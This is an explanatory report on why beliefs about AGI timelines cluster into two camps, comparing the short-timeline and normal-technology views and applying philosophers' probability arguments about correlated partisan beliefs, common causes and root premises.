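# Why beliefs about AGI timelines come in packages: a shared underlying model or motivated coherence

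## What are the two AGI timeline camps, and what needs explaining?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, though forecasters define it differently, some much more strictly than others. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or AI of comparable effect, will arrive. Ideally it is a probability distribution over years, but most people give only their median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not.

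Most people who publish an AGI timeline also have views on how quickly businesses will adopt AI, whether AI systems will speed up AI research, how hard it will be to keep very capable systems under control, and what governments ought to do. These views are surprisingly closely related to the date they predict. An informed listener who hears that someone expects AGI by 2030 can make a fair guess at the rest. In this report, a camp is a group of people who give similar answers to many questions about AI, and its package is the set of answers typical of that camp. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. For example, if two people disagree about the arrival date only because they disagree about whether AI can do AI research, then whether AI can do AI research is their crux.

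### The short-timeline package

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, belongs to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon afterwards build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* traces its biggest disagreement with the other camp to the expectation that, within two to ten years, AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. The group expects the resulting models to be able to do the things that sceptics now calculate AI cannot do.

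This camp's other beliefs fit around that loop. It holds that refining present methods with more computing power is enough to reach it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses a forecasting model built on roughly this assumption, which predicts when coding will be automated by estimating how much "effective compute" (computing power, with better algorithms counted as extra) such a system requires. The camp also expects obstacles outside the laboratory to cause little delay, because very capable AI will find ways around them. It expects progress to stay continuous but accelerate sharply once AI takes over AI research, with enormous consequences. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 statement in Asterisk written jointly with its main opponents, the *AI 2027* team mentions nanofactories and Dyson swarms (fleets of structures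 around a star that gather its energy) as things the next decade could bring.

The package also includes a high estimate of danger. This camp doubts that engineers will manage in time to align AI systems, which means training them to behave as people intend. Kokotajlo co-wrote the group's November 2026 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, and they call a pause or a substantial slowdown "incredibly urgent" if such an AI is coming in 2027.

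### The long-timeline package

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor hold the contrasting package of beliefs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, also from April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and expect its transformative effects to come "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate the core of this view as the claim that a long causal chain lies between a more capable model and a changed society. Developers have to turn the model into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and then organisations and laws have to change, which often takes collective action. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay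 have become obvious.

On this view, self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because the main limits on powerful AI lie outside the system and redesigning the system cannot remove them. Growth will be gradual, and for at least the next fifty years people will outperform the best AI in many jobs. Keeping AI under control without first solving alignment is possible and, the two authors think, not particularly hard. Governments should therefore build resilience, the capacity to adapt to harms as they appear, and worry less about the speed of the research.

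The label "long-timeline" fits Narayanan and Kapoor a little loosely, because they are mostly predicting when society will change, whereas Kokotajlo is predicting when AGI will be invented. They expect impacts to come slowly even if capabilities advance quickly, so they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a spectacular one should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. They also reject the idea that a company will finish AGI in a laboratory and then release it. They argue that a system can become AGI only through a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace of development.

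The two sides agree on more than one might expect. In July 2025, several people from the two sides spent a two-day workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. In their statement in Asterisk, they all accept that alignment remains unsolved, that AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks, and that current AI should not run critical systems on its own. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans do, but faster and cheaper. They agreed that it would probably not arrive before 2029, though one side had largely abandoned that view a year later.

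### How far apart the forecasts lie

Lifland and colleagues give the newest short-timeline figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a wider range of opinion, with answers from a standing panel of AI experts and from superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave his own numbers in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026).

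| Forecast | Event | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Automated researchers that an AI company would prefer to the world's best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
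| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

Someone could accept both the 2027 date in the first row and the 2050 date in the fourth without contradiction, because they are forecasts of different things. The 2027 date concerns a single occupation inside AI companies and assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The 2050 date is for the panel's AGI, which has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

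The second row is harder to reconcile with the panel, since AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would presumably meet the panel's definition soon afterwards, cost permitting. The experts' 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying their medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, though the product of two medians may not match anyone's forecast. Kokotajlo's group puts a comparable or larger probability on the next fourteen months. Different definitions explain some of this gap, but surely not most of it.

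The short camp's dates have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and 2030 by November 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of software engineers. The jump to 2027 followed mainly from an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that size was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model.

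The panel answered before METR's estimate came out, and its members may well be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he is not a neutral scorer. In another example, from the survey itself, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR posted a result of 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open. This is a reason to expect earlier dates from the panel next time, though a few months of fast progress in software are weaker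 evidence about when AI will meet a definition of AGI that covers every desk job.

A median also doesn't show how much forecasts vary or why. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A division into camps could therefore explain at most about half of the variation.

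### Why the agreement is puzzling

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive also tend to disagree about much else to do with it. This pattern needs explaining more than the two-decade gap between their timelines, which is unsurprising for an unprecedented technology. Aidan O'Gara, who writes about AI risk, wrote in April 2025 that views on AGI "seem suspiciously correlated". He suspected that ideas were spreading more through social networks and popular writing than through independent reasoning.

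Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a "tight bundle" and warn that anyone who mixes theirs with that of *AI 2027* risks inconsistency. Yet they also say that, past a few basic premises, their economic and safety arguments are largely different, and that a reader can coherently accept one set and not the other. This seems right, since how slowly hospitals and law firms adopt new software is little evidence of whether engineers can contain a misaligned system. People who accept both sets may do so because they share the basic premise that superintelligence is impossible or incoherent, or because they met both in the same essay, from two authors they already trusted.

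The short-timeline camp is also divided. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts American public discourse about AI by whether people think AI is good or bad, how effective they think it is, and how fast they expect it to advance. Two of her four narratives, Hype and Doom, share a belief in powerful AI and rapid progress but differ over whether the result is utopia or catastrophe. People who expect AGI soon therefore don't necessarily think it is very risky. Morris adds that beliefs about effectiveness and speed go together in many narratives, with the normal-technology view as the exception. The split between Hype and Doom is clear enough, though her account is one researcher's reading of the media and not a measured correlation.

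Many people combine views from both camps. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, yet he gives only even odds that fewer than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, which puts him partway towards the Princeton view on adoption. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a talk for journalists new to the subject, warns that beliefs vary widely within each group, so someone's rough affiliation is not enough to establish exactly what they believe. He also observes that the normal-technology view has no tribe behind it, since nobody hosts conferences or spends millions to promote it. Group loyalty therefore seems a weak explanation for beliefs on that side.

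### Two explanations and one distinction

Here are six beliefs about AI: that it will do most AI research by 2029, that AGI will follow within two years, that a shortage of real-world data will not delay AGI, that economic growth will jump, that companies will not solve alignment in time, and that governments should slow frontier development.

Anna holds all six beliefs because she accepts one premise, that AI systems will soon be able to do the work of AI researchers. She can argue from that premise to each belief, though for the last she also needs some views about what governments are for. Ben holds the same six because his friends and colleagues do, and he would feel awkward questioning any of the beliefs around them.

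Anna illustrates the first explanation, in which a single underlying model of AI progress legitimately supports many conclusions. Her premise is a root belief, meaning that it implies many other beliefs in the package or makes them more probable. Ben illustrates motivated coherence, because he keeps his beliefs consistent out of a desire to belong rather than because evidence links them. Motivated coherence also includes people who simply want to be consistent or to reach a particular conclusion.

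It is tempting to say that Anna's beliefs have a common cause and Ben's do not. But a circle of friends is a common cause too, since it produced all six. The two causes can even leave identical traces in a survey. Suppose half of a population accepts Anna's premise. Those who accept it hold each of the six beliefs with probability 0.9, those who reject it with probability 0.1, and apart from the premise the six are independent. Each belief then has 50% support. The share of people who hold all six is

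0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27,

and just as many reject all six, so more than half of the population holds one complete package or its mirror image. Had everyone settled each question by a separate coin flip, that figure would be 2 × 0.5⁶, about 3%. Now replace "accepts the premise" with "belongs to Ben's circle" and leave the probabilities alone. Every number stays the same.

The difference lies in whether the cause is evidence. If Anna's premise is true, each of the claims is more likely to be true:

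P(claim | premise) > P(claim).

Ben's membership of his circle makes it more likely that he believes a claim, but it leaves the claim itself exactly as probable as before:

P(claim | Ben is a member) = P(claim).

Anna's premise is an evidential common cause of her six beliefs, while Ben's circle of friends is a non-evidential common cause of his. This doesn't show that Anna's premise is true. If it is false, she can reason correctly from it and still be wrong on all six questions. Ben may be right on all six because he happened to choose friends whose views were correct.

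The equality in Ben's case is also idealised. If his friends have a good record of forecasting AI, their agreement is some evidence, and it isn't irrational for him to give it weight. Anna must also have heard her premise from someone, quite possibly from Ben's friends.

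## How likely is it that one camp is right about every separate question?

Suppose someone answers ten yes-or-no questions and has a 60% chance of being right about each. If the questions are independent of one another, the chance that all ten answers are right is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 1 in 165. More generally, a person who is right with probability p on each of n independent questions is right on all of them with probability pⁿ. This product rule is just the definition of independence applied over and over. Dellsén, in *Interthematic Polarization*, gives the definition for two propositions that he calls unrelated: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Learning that A is true then leaves the probability of B unchanged.

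Even very good judges do badly on long lists:

| Chance of being right on each question | All six right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% |

Someone who accepts a camp's whole package has a 0.6% chance of being right on all ten questions, but so does someone who sides with one camp on five questions and with the other camp on the remaining five. The product rule therefore gives everyone a reason not to feel sure of being right about everything, but no special reason to distrust people whose views happen to match a camp's. A perfect score is also a strict standard, since a person with 60% accuracy can still expect to get six of the ten right.

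Even for unrelated questions, the rule assumes that someone who gets one right is no more likely to get the next one right, which is false if some people are better judges than others. Suppose half of a population is right 90% of the time and the other half guesses, and so is right 50% of the time. Average accuracy is then 70%, so by the rule about 3% of people (0.7¹⁰) would get all ten questions right. The actual share is about 17%. Nearly all of these people come from the better half, and they agree with one another on all ten questions.

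### Why an opposite camp is suspicious

In *Why People Are Irrational about Politics*, Huemer (2016) accepts that a group of people who agree on many unrelated subjects could simply be good at finding the truth. But he finds it hard to explain a second group that gives the opposite answers. If its members were just bad at finding the truth, their beliefs should be unrelated to it, so their answers should scatter. For a large group to be wrong on every question, something must be steering its members away from the truth, and Huemer doesn't believe that some people are drawn to falsehood in general. He concludes that neither the liberal nor the conservative cluster in American politics is likely to be the true one.

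The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi develops this thought into a full argument in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020). He starts from nine claims that divide Americans, on abortion, carbon taxes, illegal immigration, same-sex marriage, the minimum wage, gun control, affirmative action, policing and business regulation. He thinks these questions are orthogonal, meaning roughly that the correct answer to one is no evidence about the correct answer to another, yet people's answers to them are correlated.

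Joshi's data come from a 2018 survey by Simon Cullen, who asked 406 paid online participants how far they agreed with each claim. Cullen put the question about political identity near the end so that people would be less likely to answer as partisans. Support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with the belief that police treat African Americans unfairly, and support for a carbon tax correlated at 0.38 with support for same-sex marriage. For comparison, Joshi notes that the correlation between height and weight among male students is about 0.4.

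Cullen's data were also analyzed using principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the answers that account for as much of the variation between people as possible. It found one component, in effect a left-right axis, which accounted for 44.2% of the variation. If the nine answers had been unrelated, no component would have accounted for much more than a ninth, or 11%.

These are strong patterns for survey data, but they describe loose camps. Nine answers would produce a component that explains 44.2% of the variation if every pair had a correlation of about 0.37 (ignoring the signs). If the questions were yes-or-no and split people evenly, a correlation of that size would let someone guess one answer from another correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The axis also leaves most of the variation unexplained. Joshi's argument is aimed at people near the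 ends of the axis, who confidently hold nearly all of their side's views.

The argument has five steps:

1. Two large groups give opposite answers to many orthogonal questions.
2. A member who is confident in her side's whole list must think that her side is reliable on those questions.
3. The other side gives the opposite answers, so she must also think that it gets them consistently wrong.
4. No psychologically realistic way of forming beliefs would make people consistently wrong about unrelated subjects.
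5. It is more likely that neither side has a monopoly on the truth and that members of both hold their views for reasons that have little to do with it. She should therefore moderate her beliefs.

Joshi compares this with a difficult physics quiz taken by the general public. The physicists agree with one another and most other people disagree with them, but this is no reason for the physicists to doubt themselves. If each question has two options, laypeople will get about half the questions right by guessing, and their answers will vary from person to person. Only the physicists' answers will form a cluster, so guessing can't explain why American politics has two.

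### What it takes to be wrong every time

The argument depends on the difference between being unreliable and being anti-reliable. An unreliable person's answers have little or nothing to do with the truth, while an anti-reliable person is wrong more often than chance. Piovarchy (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, gives the example of predicting coin tosses. Predictions that are right half the time tell us nothing, but predictions that are always wrong are as useful as ones that are always right, because we can bet on the opposite. Being wrong every time is also as hard as being right every time, since it requires something that connects the person's answers to the correct ones.

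Piovarchy has a good explanation for why anti-reliable people seem more common than they are. People who know very little score close to 0% on open questions, such as who the current president is. We then imagine that they would do as badly on yes-or-no questions, but they would score about 50% on those. In the few convincing examples, a person is usually anti-reliable only because someone else is reliable. Piovarchy imagines a security guard who attends lectures by scientists who are consistently right, and who adopts the opposite of whatever they say because he believes they are part of a conspiracy.

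If your opponents are anti-reliable on a subject, learning that they agree with you about it should also make you less confident. *Zetetic intransigence and democratic participation* (Joshi, 2025) gives the example of an airport car park that your side thinks needs expanding. If you learn that the other side thinks so too, you should be less sure that it does. Hardly anyone reacts to agreement this way, which suggests that few people really think of their opponents as anti-reliable in general.

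But people can be wrong in the same direction about a whole subject. The economist Bryan Caplan found that the American public systematically disagrees with economists about trade, profits and employment. Joshi replies that the public's answers vary more than a camp's do, and that evolution offers an explanation, because our economic intuitions formed in small groups. This seems right, but it also means that a single widespread bias can make people anti-reliable on many questions, so the fourth step fails wherever someone can identify such a bias. Joshi accepts that this could happen, and claims only that the partisan has to supply the explanation.

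### Ways out for the partisan

Joshi thinks most explanations a partisan might offer don't work. If one side were less intelligent, its members would guess more, which would make them unreliable but not anti-reliable. The research he cites also finds no significant difference in intelligence between the two sides.

Distrust of experts is a more promising explanation, because people who reject good sources will often end up with false beliefs. American conservatives are more sceptical than liberals about climate science. But Joshi argues that conservatives are often closer to economists' views than the left is, and that liberals are more inclined to regard astrology as scientific. Both sides also misread data when the correct reading conflicts with their politics.

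Other psychological differences are real but don't show which side is mistaken. Some psychologists have found that conservatives pay more attention than liberals to threats and other negative things. Whether that is an error depends on how dangerous the world is, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

Joshi's most serious candidate for how one side could be right on every disputed question draws on the work of Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist. Haidt distinguishes five foundations of moral judgement: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. On his account, liberals respond mainly to the first two, while conservatives respond about equally to all five. A liberal could say that the last three are leftovers of evolution that lead people astray. Conservatives would then be right about many things, since they also care about suffering and fairness, but wrong on exactly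 the questions where the two sides differ. A conservative can reply that the last three foundations reveal moral truths liberals miss. Joshi also worries about the questionnaire behind the theory. It measures sanctity partly by asking whether chastity is an important virtue, which is more likely to pick out conservatives than a question about, for example, wasting food or damaging the environment.

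In a two-party system, both sides have an incentive to build a coalition by tying false beliefs together, including the side of a partisan who might also accuse powerful interests on the other side of doing so.

Finally, she can deny that the questions are orthogonal. A principle might connect them, for example that helping the worst-off matters most. Joshi replies that people who accept this principle can still disagree about whether a minimum wage helps the poor or puts them out of work. He thinks religious principles may connect abortion with same-sex marriage. But finding a principle for each group of questions raises the same problem about the principles. If five principles lie behind the nine questions, one can still ask why the other side is wrong about all five.

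Joshi's argument gets weaker as fewer principles underlie the package. He concedes that if a single principle lies behind all of it, the clustering creates no special problem, only the ordinary worry that people disagree and that their upbringing and the company they keep influence what they believe. His reason is that one core error can easily produce many others, as when an engineer plans a moon landing with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity.

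### How much to moderate

Joshi thinks the pressure to moderate grows with the number of orthogonal questions, how tightly opinions cluster and how far apart the clusters are. A person with a mixture of views doesn't face this pressure, but may still have formed those views badly. His example is Bill, who forms his political opinions by reading tea leaves and ends up with four conservative and five liberal ones. Switching a few of one's own beliefs at random would be no better.

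Joshi recommends two main remedies. The first is to become less confident, because the existence of the two clusters is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone formed her beliefs rather than about their subject. The second is to seek out the opposing side's evidence. Someone who has read only about the harm done by minimum wages should read the research on the other side, which may change her mind. Joshi also suggests holding less extreme versions of the same view, such as favouring a minimum wage of $12 instead of $15.

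The second remedy seems better, because general doubt lowers confidence in true and false beliefs alike, whereas new evidence can be used to tell them apart. It also fits Joshi's diagnosis, since he allows that both sides may be reasoning well from different, one-sided sets of facts.

The adjustment for a single disagreement can be quite small. Joshi takes two people who are 90% and 60% reliable on some subject. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so, if their errors are independent, the first person's confidence should become

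(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86.

If the second person were only guessing, the first could stay 90% confident. If the second were right 40% of the time, the disagreement should raise the first person's confidence to about 93%. A partisan who doesn't lower her confidence at all when her opponents disagree is therefore treating them as no more reliable than chance.

### Why being in a camp might be good news

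The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks clustering has the opposite effect from the one Huemer and Joshi claim. In *The Rational Partisan*, he first objects that one side can be right about everything without the other being anti-reliable. Liberals and conservatives agree on an enormous number of political questions. Both think slavery should be illegal and America should not launch a nuclear attack on Britain. We don't notice these questions because nobody argues about them. If we look only at disputed questions, we leave out most of the ones the mistaken side gets right.

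The same selection happens in AI. The July 2025 workshop with people from both camps produced a long list of shared beliefs, but these get less attention than the disputed ones.

Selection doesn't explain why the mistaken people agree with one another, so Hedden offers a model. A large population faces a set of orthogonal yes-or-no questions. Some people think independently, and each has the same chance p, greater than one half, of getting any question right. Their successes are independent across people and questions. Everyone else picks at random one of a few opinion leaders, who are ordinary independent thinkers, and copies all of that leader's answers.

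The independent thinkers will form a cluster around the truth, even though hardly any of them reach it. The probability of one particular set of n answers with m right is

pᵐ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ,

which increases with m whenever p is above one half. The completely correct set is therefore more common than any other single set. With a million independent thinkers, ten questions and p = 0.6, the expected numbers are:

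| Questions right | Different sets of answers | People giving each set | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6,047 | 6,047 |
| 9 | 10 | 4,031 | 40,311 |
| 8 | 45 | 2,687 | 120,932 |
| 6 | 210 | 1,194 | 250,823 |
| 0 | 1 | 105 | 105 |

Far more people get six of the ten questions right than get all ten. But there are 210 different ways to get exactly six right, so those people hold many different combinations of answers, while everyone who gets all ten right holds the same one.

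Now suppose that 50,000 people copy a leader who had a 60% chance of being right on each of ten questions and got six right. They form a second cluster, whose members are all wrong on the same four questions. Someone who looked only at those four disputed questions would call them anti-reliable, even though their leader was more likely than not to be right on each one. This answers Joshi's third and fourth steps, because it shows that a large group can be wrong about everything in dispute without any strange psychology if its members share one person's ordinary mistakes.

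Followers needn't be irrational either. Hedden points out that on average they are right as often as independent thinkers, because their leaders are independent thinkers. If the leaders were right more often than everyone else, following one might even be rational.

### Why each disputed answer still gets only even odds

Suppose you learn that your answers match the centre of one of two clusters, but you have no idea which cluster formed around the truth. In Hedden's model, learning this raises your chance of being right about everything from 0.006 to about 0.5, which is why he calls membership good news.

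Where the two clusters agree, your confidence in their answer should rise from 0.6 to nearly 1, because one of the clusters is right about every question. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so your confidence should fall from 0.6 to about 0.5 if you have no reason to favour your own cluster.

The whole list can become more probable while some of its parts become less so, because the disputed answers are now either all right or all wrong. If there are four of them, your chance of getting all four right has risen from 0.6⁴, or about 13%, to 50%, and your chance of getting all four wrong has risen from about 3% to 50%. Over the whole list of ten, you can now expect eight right answers instead of six, with six from the agreed questions and an average of two from the disputed four.

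On Hedden's model, then, a partisan can believe that she may well be right about everything, but without further evidence she should give her side only even odds on any question that the two sides dispute. On those questions he asks for at least as much moderation as Joshi does, and someone who was 90% sure of each answer would have to lower her confidence far more than in Joshi's example of two people.

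The most important thing that could break the tie is direct evidence about the question, such as studies of how a minimum wage affects employment. Hedden doesn't think the existence of two camps cancels this evidence, so a person who has examined it carefully may be much more than 50% confident.

Introspection could also help. Someone who remembers working out her answers independently has good, though not conclusive, evidence that she is in the truth cluster. Someone who realises that he copied a leader should conclude that he is in the follower cluster and, if there are only two clusters, become nearly certain of the other side's answers. Ben, who took his AI beliefs from his friends, would have to adopt the views of the opposite camp. This strange result follows only because, in the model, one of the two clusters always has the truth. If both camps consist of followers, Ben learns very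 little from his discovery. People are also poor judges of whom they have followed. Joshi cites an experiment in which participants denied that their party had influenced them, though it clearly had.

Finally, Hedden suggests looking at the shape of each cluster. All possible sets of answers can be laid out on a flat surface, with similar sets close together and a column above each showing how many people hold it. The truth cluster looks like a cone, because many independent thinkers get one or two answers wrong. In the table above, each set with a single error has two-thirds as many people as the fully correct set. A follower cluster looks more like a cylinder, because followers copy the whole list, so few people hold a slightly different one.

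Hedden admits that the contrast disappears if followers copy imperfectly. If they copy each answer with probability 0.9, the resulting cone has exactly the same shape as one formed by independent thinkers who are right 90% of the time. A cone could therefore come from copying or independent thinking, though a cylinder would be good evidence of copying. Justen's remark that beliefs vary widely within each AI tribe rules out little besides a perfect cylinder.

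### What the reply needs

Hedden's model shows that clustered beliefs are not suspicious in themselves. Its optimistic conclusion applies to actual camps only under further assumptions, some of which look doubtful for AI.

First, the population has to be large for a cluster of independent thinkers to be visible. The number of people who have seriously worked out their own views on AGI may be nearer 500 than a million. With 500 independent thinkers and p = 0.6, about three would be right on all ten questions, and about two would hold each of the ten sets of answers with a single error. Those groups would be too small to notice, so the only visible camps would be those that had formed around opinion leaders.

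Hedden says that the truth cluster needn't be large or prominent, and he doesn't claim that either American party is it. If there is only a 10% chance that one of the two visible camps is the truth cluster, a member's chance of being right about everything is about 5%. This is still eight times better than 0.6%, but it gives little reason to trust the package. The even odds on disputed questions are more secure, because they require only that one side is right and that nothing favours either. They hold even if nobody is right about everything.

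The independent thinkers must also beat chance on every question, and they must make their mistakes independently. If misleading evidence gives them only a 40% chance of being right on one of the ten questions, the most common set of answers, the "truth cluster", will include a wrong answer to that question. This seems a serious possibility for AGI, because nobody has built it and most forecasters study the same few benchmarks and trends.

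For the same reason, claims that the AI camps agree on deserve less than the near-certainty the model gives them. At the workshop, the camps shared a forecast of no strong AGI before 2029, which one side has already largely dropped.

Joshi never shows that the people on the mistaken side reached their errors separately, which weakens his argument. If they copied those errors, being wrong about many subjects is no harder to explain than being wrong about one. Even so, a confident partisan needs some reason to think that her own side didn't copy its answers too, and her agreement with the rest of her side can't be that reason.

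### Are AGI questions orthogonal?

Both arguments concern orthogonal questions, so they apply to AI only to the extent that questions about AI are orthogonal. Joshi counts two questions as orthogonal if a position on one doesn't commit you to a position on the other. Hedden objects that this definition is too broad, since supporting public health care doesn't commit anyone to supporting public education, yet the two are clearly related. He proposes that two beliefs are orthogonal if they are probabilistically independent given only the direct evidence about their subjects, leaving aside all evidence about who believes what.

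Most of Anna's six beliefs about AI fail this test. If AI does most AI research by 2029, AGI within the following two years is more likely, and so is a jump in economic growth. A shortage of real-world data severe enough to delay AGI would probably also slow the automation of research. Companies are also less likely to solve alignment in time if AGI comes earlier, because they would have less time to work on it.

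Some related questions are much closer to being independent. The difficulty of alignment, as opposed to whether anyone will solve it by a given year, has little to do with when AGI arrives. Similarly, the speed of adoption has little to do with how hard it would be to contain a misaligned system. Whether governments should slow frontier development depends partly on how dangerous it is, but also on how much one trusts governments and how one weighs future benefits against present risks. The split between Hype and Doom also suggests that expecting AGI early doesn't by itself determine how dangerous someone thinks it will be.

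The chance of being right about every question falls quickly as the number of independent questions grows. Someone with a 60% chance of being right about each question has a 36% chance of getting two right but a 5% chance of getting six right.

The questions also differ in form from the ones in Joshi's survey. The question of when AGI will arrive is open-ended, and if it arrives in 2040, a camp that said 2030 and a camp that said 2060 will both have been wrong. One camp's error about the date is therefore not evidence for the other camp's answer. Hedden's result extends to questions with more than two answers, but only if people are more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer. That is a strong assumption to make about predictions of the year an unprecedented technology will arrive.

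Consistent error is also easier to explain in an AI camp than in an American party. If progress is accelerating, someone who always expects the near future to resemble the recent past will underestimate benchmark scores, automation and economic growth. Someone who is easily impressed by demonstrations could overestimate all three. Each camp can explain the other's errors in one of these ways, much as liberals and conservatives can use Haidt's moral foundations to explain each other's, and only direct evidence can decide between them.

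Hedden's test can be hard to apply because someone who has met the same beliefs together for years, in the same essays and from the same friends, may mistake familiarity for a connection between them. To show that two of them are connected, she has to explain how the truth of one would make the other more likely, without mentioning anyone who believes both.

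## Which AGI beliefs follow from a single underlying model?

When a barometer falls, a storm often follows, although neither causes the other. Both result from a drop in air pressure. A falling barometer is therefore a reason to expect a storm, but you learn nothing more from it if you already know the air pressure.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach generalised this pattern in *The Direction of Time* (1956). According to his common cause principle, if A and B occur together more often than chance would allow, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause, C. Once we know that C is present, A and B are independent:

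P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

where the vertical bar means "given". The same holds once we know that C is absent. Philosophers say that C screens off A from B.

For beliefs, A and B could stand for being right about two questions, and C for being right about the root belief behind them. How closely A and B go together then depends on how much difference the root makes to each:

Suppose two claims about AGI, A and B, are independent of each other once we know whether a third claim, C, is true. Then P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]. If C is uncertain, A and B are therefore positively correlated when C makes both more likely or both less likely.

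The left side is zero if A and B are independent. Each square bracket is the difference that C makes to one belief. Because the brackets are multiplied together, C can't make A and B strongly correlated if it hardly affects B, however much it affects A.

Reichenbach's principle covers causes of any kind, so Ben's circle of friends could screen off his beliefs from one another just as well as Anna's premise screens off hers. The single-model explanation holds only if the common cause is a premise like Anna's.

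### One wrong number

The engineer in Joshi's moon-landing example thinks that falling objects on the moon accelerate at 2.62 m/s², but the true figure is 1.62 m/s². She will therefore overestimate her spacecraft's weight on the surface by 62%. For a drop from a given height, she will also overestimate its landing speed by 27% and underestimate how long the fall takes by 21%.

A person who is mistaken about the moon's gravity but reasons faultlessly will get every question that depends on it wrong, and anyone who knows about her mistake can predict the direction of each error. Someone who guessed would be too high on some questions and too low on others, with no predictable pattern. The mistaken person has no special reason to be wrong about the distance from the Earth to the moon, since she doesn't need the moon's gravity to work it out.

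Joshi's political example is Bob, a libertarian who thinks the state should provide police, courts and a few other public goods but no social welfare. If that principle is false, Bob will probably be wrong about healthcare spending, unemployment insurance and housing subsidies. Joshi says his challenge to partisans doesn't apply to Bob, Marxists or anyone else who derives their politics from a core principle. They can still hold the principle for a bad reason, such as admiration for a charismatic speaker.

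Most principles settle fewer questions than the moon's gravity does. Joshi points out that American conservatives, who favour small government, often want to spend more on border security, and that favouring small government doesn't justify restrictions on abortion or marriage. Even where a principle is relevant, people who share it can disagree about the facts, as they do about the minimum wage.

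### Six beliefs from one root

Suppose a root belief has a 50% chance of being right. Six other beliefs depend on it, and each has a 90% chance of being right if the root is right and a 30% chance if the root is wrong. The six are independent of each other given whether the root is right. The 30% is above zero because people can reach the right answer even with a wrong root belief, perhaps from direct evidence.

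Each belief then has a 60% chance of being right, but the chance that all six are right is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.27.

For six independent beliefs of the same accuracy, it would be 0.6⁶, or about 0.05. The shared root also makes it much more likely that all six are wrong:

0.5 × 0.1⁶ + 0.5 × 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.06,

compared with 0.4⁶, or about 0.004, for independent beliefs.

We can find the correlation between any two of the beliefs from the earlier formula. The root makes a difference of 0.6 to each, so the right side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. Dividing this by 0.6 × 0.4, the variance of each answer, gives a correlation of 0.375.

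Nine beliefs that depended on one root in this way would cluster about as strongly as the nine answers in the survey behind Joshi's argument. So clustering this strong is not evidence against a single root, though it doesn't show that American politics has one.

Suppose 1,000 people think about the six questions independently, and each has an even chance of getting the root right.

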